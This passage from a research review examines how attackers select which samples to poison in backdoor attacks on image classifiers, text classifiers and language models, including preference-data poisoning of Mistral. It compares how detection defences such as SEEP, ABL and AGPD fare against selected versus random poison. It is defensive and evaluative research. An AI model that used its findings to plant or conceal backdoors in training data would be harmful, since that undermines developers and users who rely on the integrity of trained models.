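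The figures at low rates are also uncertain. Each comes from a single training run, which is probably why the ASR is higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. The run at 0.1% was unusually successful, as three runs at that rate averaged 10.5%. The true drop between 0.1% and 0.01% may therefore be smaller than the table shows, though still large.

It is unclear whether selection would help at such low rates. The ASR could rise a lot, but LPS made no difference with 27 images, and neither did the DPO score with 0.1% of preference pairs. SAILS did help in a fine-tuning task where most random sets failed completely, but it needs hundreds of trial runs, and an attacker can't repeat pretraining hundreds of times.

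## How selection affects detection

Papers on selection often link small poison sets to stealth. Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates below 1% partly because such attacks are more likely to escape human inspection, and Yang and colleagues note that larger poison sets are more exposed to filtering. Both arguments concern the number of poisoned samples. Few experiments test whether a selected sample is harder to detect than a random one.

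### Four meanings of stealth

"Stealth" can mean at least four things in this literature:

| Meaning | Who might notice the attack | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker alters few samples | Anyone who checks part of the dataset | Improves if the attacker uses the advantage to poison fewer samples |
| Each sample looks normal to a person | A human reviewer | Depends on which samples the method prefers |
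| The samples do not stand out in the model's features or training record | A defender running a detector | Has to be measured |
| The model behaves normally without the trigger | A developer testing the model | Very small, because random selection already achieves this |

The small number of poisoned samples is the only effect that follows from what selection is designed to do. An attacker could instead poison the usual number of samples to get a higher ASR.

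Sample selection can do little to improve a backdoored model's normal behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was between 94.2% and 94.5% with all seven methods, compared with 94.4% for an unpoisoned model. In the main experiments of Muhamed and colleagues, the models showed the backdoor behaviour on fewer than 5% of inputs without the trigger with every selection method.

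### Whether fewer samples are harder to detect

Suppose a defender has a chance v of catching any particular poisoned sample, independently of the others. If the attacker poisons k samples, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − v)^k

In the earlier experiment with the RD score, 35 selected images worked about as well as 55 random ones. If the defender inspects a random 2% of the dataset, the probability that the inspection includes at least one poisoned image is 67% with 55 poisoned images and 51% with 35. The argument that fewer samples are harder to detect is correct here because a random inspection is equally likely to include any image.

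Most defenders would look at suspicious samples first, though, so v may be higher for selected samples. In this example, the attacker's advantage disappears if v rises from 2% to about 3.1%. In general, reducing the number of samples by a fraction s gives no advantage if v grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − s). For example, halving the number of samples doesn't help if each one is twice as likely to be caught.

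Many detectors search for a group of similar samples, and small groups can be harder to find. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, tested this on text classifiers by varying the poisoning rate. The trigger was a pattern of synonym substitutions. The table shows the ASR that remained after each defence on QNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question:

| Poisoning rate | No defence | ABL | DAN | SEEP |
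|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 41.3% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 16.4% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 19.1% | 15.6% |

ABL (anti-backdoor learning) identifies samples whose loss falls quickly early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them. DAN compares each sample's features with those of trusted clean samples. SEEP, explained below, uses the training record. All three did worst at 1%, where ABL picked the wrong samples to unlearn.

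This pattern did not appear on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. ABL failed at every rate, and SEEP did slightly better at 1% than at 20%. A smaller poison set therefore helps the attacker against some detectors on some data. The smallest poison set on QNLI contained about 1,000 samples, far more than the 20 images that Yang and colleagues poisoned on CIFAR-10.

### Samples that seem mislabelled

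In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned image has a wrong label, but some of these labels are more obviously wrong than others. LPS tended to select easily recognisable objects on Tiny-ImageNet, and DFCS selects typical images. A reviewer should easily spot a clear picture of a truck labelled "bird". FUS selected many trucks when the target was "automobile", and a reviewer could more easily overlook a truck with that label. These are inferences from the kinds of images each method selected, not results from tests with human reviewers.

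Software can also check labels. Turner and colleagues, for example, ranked images by how poorly their labels fit. The RD score measures nearly the same thing, so poisoned samples with high RD scores should appear near the top of a defender's ranking.

Clean-label attacks are designed to pass this kind of check, but selecting hard samples may give up part of that advantage. Suppose the attacker poisons the 500 hardest of the 5,000 bird images, and a defender reviews the 500 bird images whose labels fit worst. If the attacker had selected images at random, about 50 of the reviewed images would be poisoned on average. Selecting hard images could make that number several times higher if the same images are hard for both the defender's model and the surrogate.

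The defender still has to recognise the poison among those images. Ordinary datasets also contain unusual birds, so an unusual bird is not evidence of an attack, and deleting them all could make the model worse at recognising such birds. The defender also has to train their classifier on trusted data, because a classifier trained on the poisoned dataset can learn the trigger and then classify the poisoned birds easily.

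### Detectors based on the training record

SEEP relies on the tendency of models to become unusually confident about poisoned samples. The defender trains a model on the suspect data for E epochs and records the probability p_e that it gives to each sample's label after epoch e. The score of a sample is:

μ = (1/E) × Σₑ 1 / (1 − p_e)

The defender takes the 1% of samples with the highest scores as seeds. For each seed, the defender adds the five nearest samples in the model's last hidden layer, then repeats this with the new samples. The search stops when the new samples no longer resemble the seeds closely enough. The defender then removes everything found and trains a new model.

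At a poisoning rate of 20%, this missed between 0.3% and 2.4% of the poisoned samples on average, depending on the dataset. It also removed between 0.4% and 13.4% of the clean samples.

SEEP can still detect the often-forgotten samples that FUS selects, because its score gives most weight to the epochs in which the model is most confident. Suppose the model gives a poisoned sample's label probabilities of 0.999, 0.1 and 0.999 in three epochs. Its score is about 667, while a clean sample at 0.99 throughout scores 100. With an ordinary average of the probabilities, the poisoned sample would score 0.70 and the clean one 0.99. A sample on which the model never becomes confident would be harder to detect.

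He and colleagues did not test selected poison, but their synonym trigger gives some idea of what happens when a model learns the backdoor slowly. They compared the full method with a version that removes the same number of samples using only the training record:

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | Training record only | Full SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
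| SST-2 | Synonyms | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| QNLI | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| QNLI | Synonyms | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% |

He and colleagues suggest that the model takes longer to connect the synonyms with the target label, so its confidence is a weaker clue. The search for neighbours made up for much of this. The 29.4% rate that remained on SST-2 is also close to the lowest one could expect, because even an unpoisoned model gave the target label to 22.4% of these altered sentences.

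A filtered poison set might cause a similar problem for the first step of SEEP, but because of the samples rather than the trigger. The second step would still work if the model's features place the poisoned samples close together. Both predictions are untested.

A simpler problem is that a very small poison set can't fill the seed set. The same 1% rule would select 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, so if only 20 images were poisoned, at least 480 of the seeds would be clean, whether or not the attacker had chosen the 20 at random.

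### Detectors based on activations and responses

Other detectors examine activations, the internal values that a model computes for each sample. Some assume that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate groups. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use gradients, which measure how the output for a sample's label would respond to small changes in its activations. A truck and a bird with the same label usually need different changes to increase that output, so the gradients in the target class point in unusually varied directions.

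Their method, AGPD, first finds the class with the most varied directions. Within that class, it removes the samples whose directions differ most from that of a trusted clean sample. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | What it examines | Poison found, patch | Poison found, blended | Poison found, average of 12 attacks | Clean images flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
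| Activation clustering | Groups of activations | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Spectral signatures | The main direction in which activations vary | 17% | 28% | 11% | 3% |
| SCAn | Whether a class consists of two components | 96% | 100% | 73% | 1% |
| ABL | How quickly the loss falls | 90% | 82% | 43% | 7% |
| AGPD | Directions of activation gradients | 90% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |

The reported error rates imply that about 10% of the training images, or 5,000, contained the patch or the blended picture. Activation clustering found none of them even at that rate, so it is too weak a detector to show whether selected poison is harder to find than randomly chosen poison.

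Filtering could make the activations of poisoned samples easier or harder to detect, depending on the selection method. Trucks that FUS selects for the target "automobile" probably already have features close to the target class, which would make them harder to separate from clean automobiles. The RD score favours samples far from the target label, which could make them easier to separate.

AGPD might still detect a very small poison set. Its measure of variety compares every sample in a class with the one whose gradient direction is most extreme, so a single outlier can produce a high value. A single unusual but clean image in another class can do the same, so false alarms could become a bigger problem. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result.

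*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the responses in the training data. It first flags responses that differ greatly from those of a reference model, then groups them by wording, giving more weight to rare words. Poisoned responses form compact groups because they all express the same target behaviour, while clean responses are more spread out. The method beat earlier detectors on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset.

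Careful selection should do little to hide poisoned samples from this approach when the attacker uses a fixed response. In each of Muhamed and colleagues' three main tasks, all poisoned samples have the same response, so the distance between their responses is zero whichever requests the attacker chooses. Careful selection can only reduce the number of samples that share the response. Swapped preference pairs are different because their harmful responses come from the original dataset and vary in wording.

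### Measured comparisons of selected and random poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Mistral on preference data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned, then tried to detect the poisoned pairs by their loss. Filtering out the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether they had selected those pairs for poisoning at random, by gradient or by DPO score. Filtering out pairs with a low loss removed about 60% of the poisoned pairs selected by DPO score, but few of those selected by the other two methods.

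The one successful filter therefore worked only on the more effective poison. If selection made poison stealthier, one would expect the opposite. The result also contradicts the simple prediction that hard samples have a high loss, possibly because the two responses in a high-scoring pair are easy to tell apart. Once the model has learned the trigger, it can confidently prefer the harmful response when the trigger is present, just as it would prefer the harmless one without it.

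Given this result, the paper's abstract is too broad in claiming that these attacks can evade existing anomaly detection, though two other tests do support the claim. The poisoned pairs did not stand out in the features of the last layer, and when the researchers grouped the pairs by gradient, the mostly poisoned groups contained only one to five pairs each.

Finding 60% of the poison might also not be enough. It would leave about 850 poisoned pairs, or 2% of the dataset, and selected pairs making up 1% were enough to create a strong backdoor in Mistral. But the remaining pairs could be less effective than average, and the filters were not tested at the lower poisoning rates where selection matters most.

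For images, Zhu and colleagues measured how well attacks survived six defences, with 108 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The last column averages their results:

| Trigger | Selection | ASR, no defence | ASR after ABL | Average ASR after six defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random | 69.7% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| Patch | FUS | 69.0% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Patch | LPS | 81.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Blended | Random | 53.2% | 30.1% | 25.6% |
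| Blended | FUS | 49.0% | 29.2% | 25.8% |
| Blended | LPS | 59.7% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Wave, clean-label | Random | 12.6% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| Wave, clean-label | FUS | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Wave, clean-label | LPS | 41.3% | 34.1% | 32.5% |
| Optimised pattern | Random | 89.4% | 51.7% | 39.7% |
| Optimised pattern | FUS | 82.9% | 48.9% | 35.4% |
| Optimised pattern | LPS | 93.8% | 62.7% | 49.2% |

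LPS had the highest average with all four triggers, but this does not show that its samples are harder to detect. The other five defences repair a trained model and do not search for poisoned samples, and a backdoor that starts stronger can stay stronger after the same repair. Much of the difference also comes from one defence, which prunes parts of the network. Without it, LPS and random selection are almost equal for the optimised pattern, at about 47% each.

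ABL is the most relevant of the six because it looks for samples that the model learns quickly. After ABL, FUS had about the same ASR as random selection with the patch and a slightly lower ASR with the other triggers, whereas it should have had a higher ASR if slow learning made poisoned samples harder to detect. With the patch, ABL left about 27% of the original ASR with random selection and 28% with LPS, so there is no sign that LPS made the images harder to isolate. LPS kept a somewhat larger share than random selection with the blended picture and the optimised pattern. ABL also reduced clean accuracy from about 94% to between 62% and 77%, which few developers would accept.

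There is less evidence about the methods that choose whole sets. Yang and colleagues tested their 20-image patch attack against three defences (Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and MM-BD), but they do not claim that DFCS is harder to detect, and they leave broader tests to future work. Muhamed and colleagues did not test SAILS against active defences. They optimised only the strength of the backdoor and acknowledge that a real attacker would also have to consider stealth.

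### The trade-off between strength and stealth

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) argues that random selection itself makes poisoned samples easier to detect. It reports that selecting samples for stealth instead makes an attack more resistant to defences, but usually lowers its attack success rate when there is no defence.

Wu, Sun and colleagues also note that existing selection methods overlook how selection affects stealth. An attacker who selects samples only for strength therefore cannot count on the attack being stealthy. Selecting for strength may still help stealth somewhat, since a stronger set allows the attacker to poison fewer samples, but the best samples for strength and for stealth differ in at least some attacks.

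### Testing defences against selected poison

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that testing a defence only on random or influence-guided poison greatly understates what an attacker can do. A defence that removes half of the poisoned samples may stop an attack that uses random ones but fail against a well-chosen set, because the remaining half may be enough to keep the backdoor working. They estimate that a typical search for such a set costs only about $75 to $150 in cloud computing.

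Tests on random poison can also make a defence look worse than it is. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, the low-loss filter would have looked nearly useless if tested only on random pairs. Results on random poison are therefore not a reliable lower or upper limit on how well a defence works.

A related problem arises in evaluating attacks that try to change a model's answer on one test sample. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averages over randomly chosen targets mix easy and hard cases. For some classes, the average success rate was 47% on targets that the model classified confidently in clean training, compared with 94% on easier ones. Averaging over targets therefore overstates the threat to the hard ones, whereas averaging over random poison sets can understate the threat from an attacker who chooses poison samples carefully.

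Defence tests also tend to use larger poison sets than selection research does. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, ran its own tests at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest rate is 250 images, more than twelve times as many as DFCS needed. The review also tested the defences on unpoisoned data, which matters because a filter aimed at hard samples could remove many useful clean ones.

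An evaluation should therefore state how many samples the attacker poisoned, how the attacker chose them, how many trial runs the search used and whether the attacker knew about the defence. Muhamed and colleagues specifically call for researchers to report the size of the search.

Two comparisons would help separate the attack's strength from its detectability. Comparing random and selected sets of the same size would show how much selection strengthens the attack. Comparing a larger random set with a smaller selected set that reaches the same ASR without a defence would show whether using fewer samples makes the attack harder to detect.
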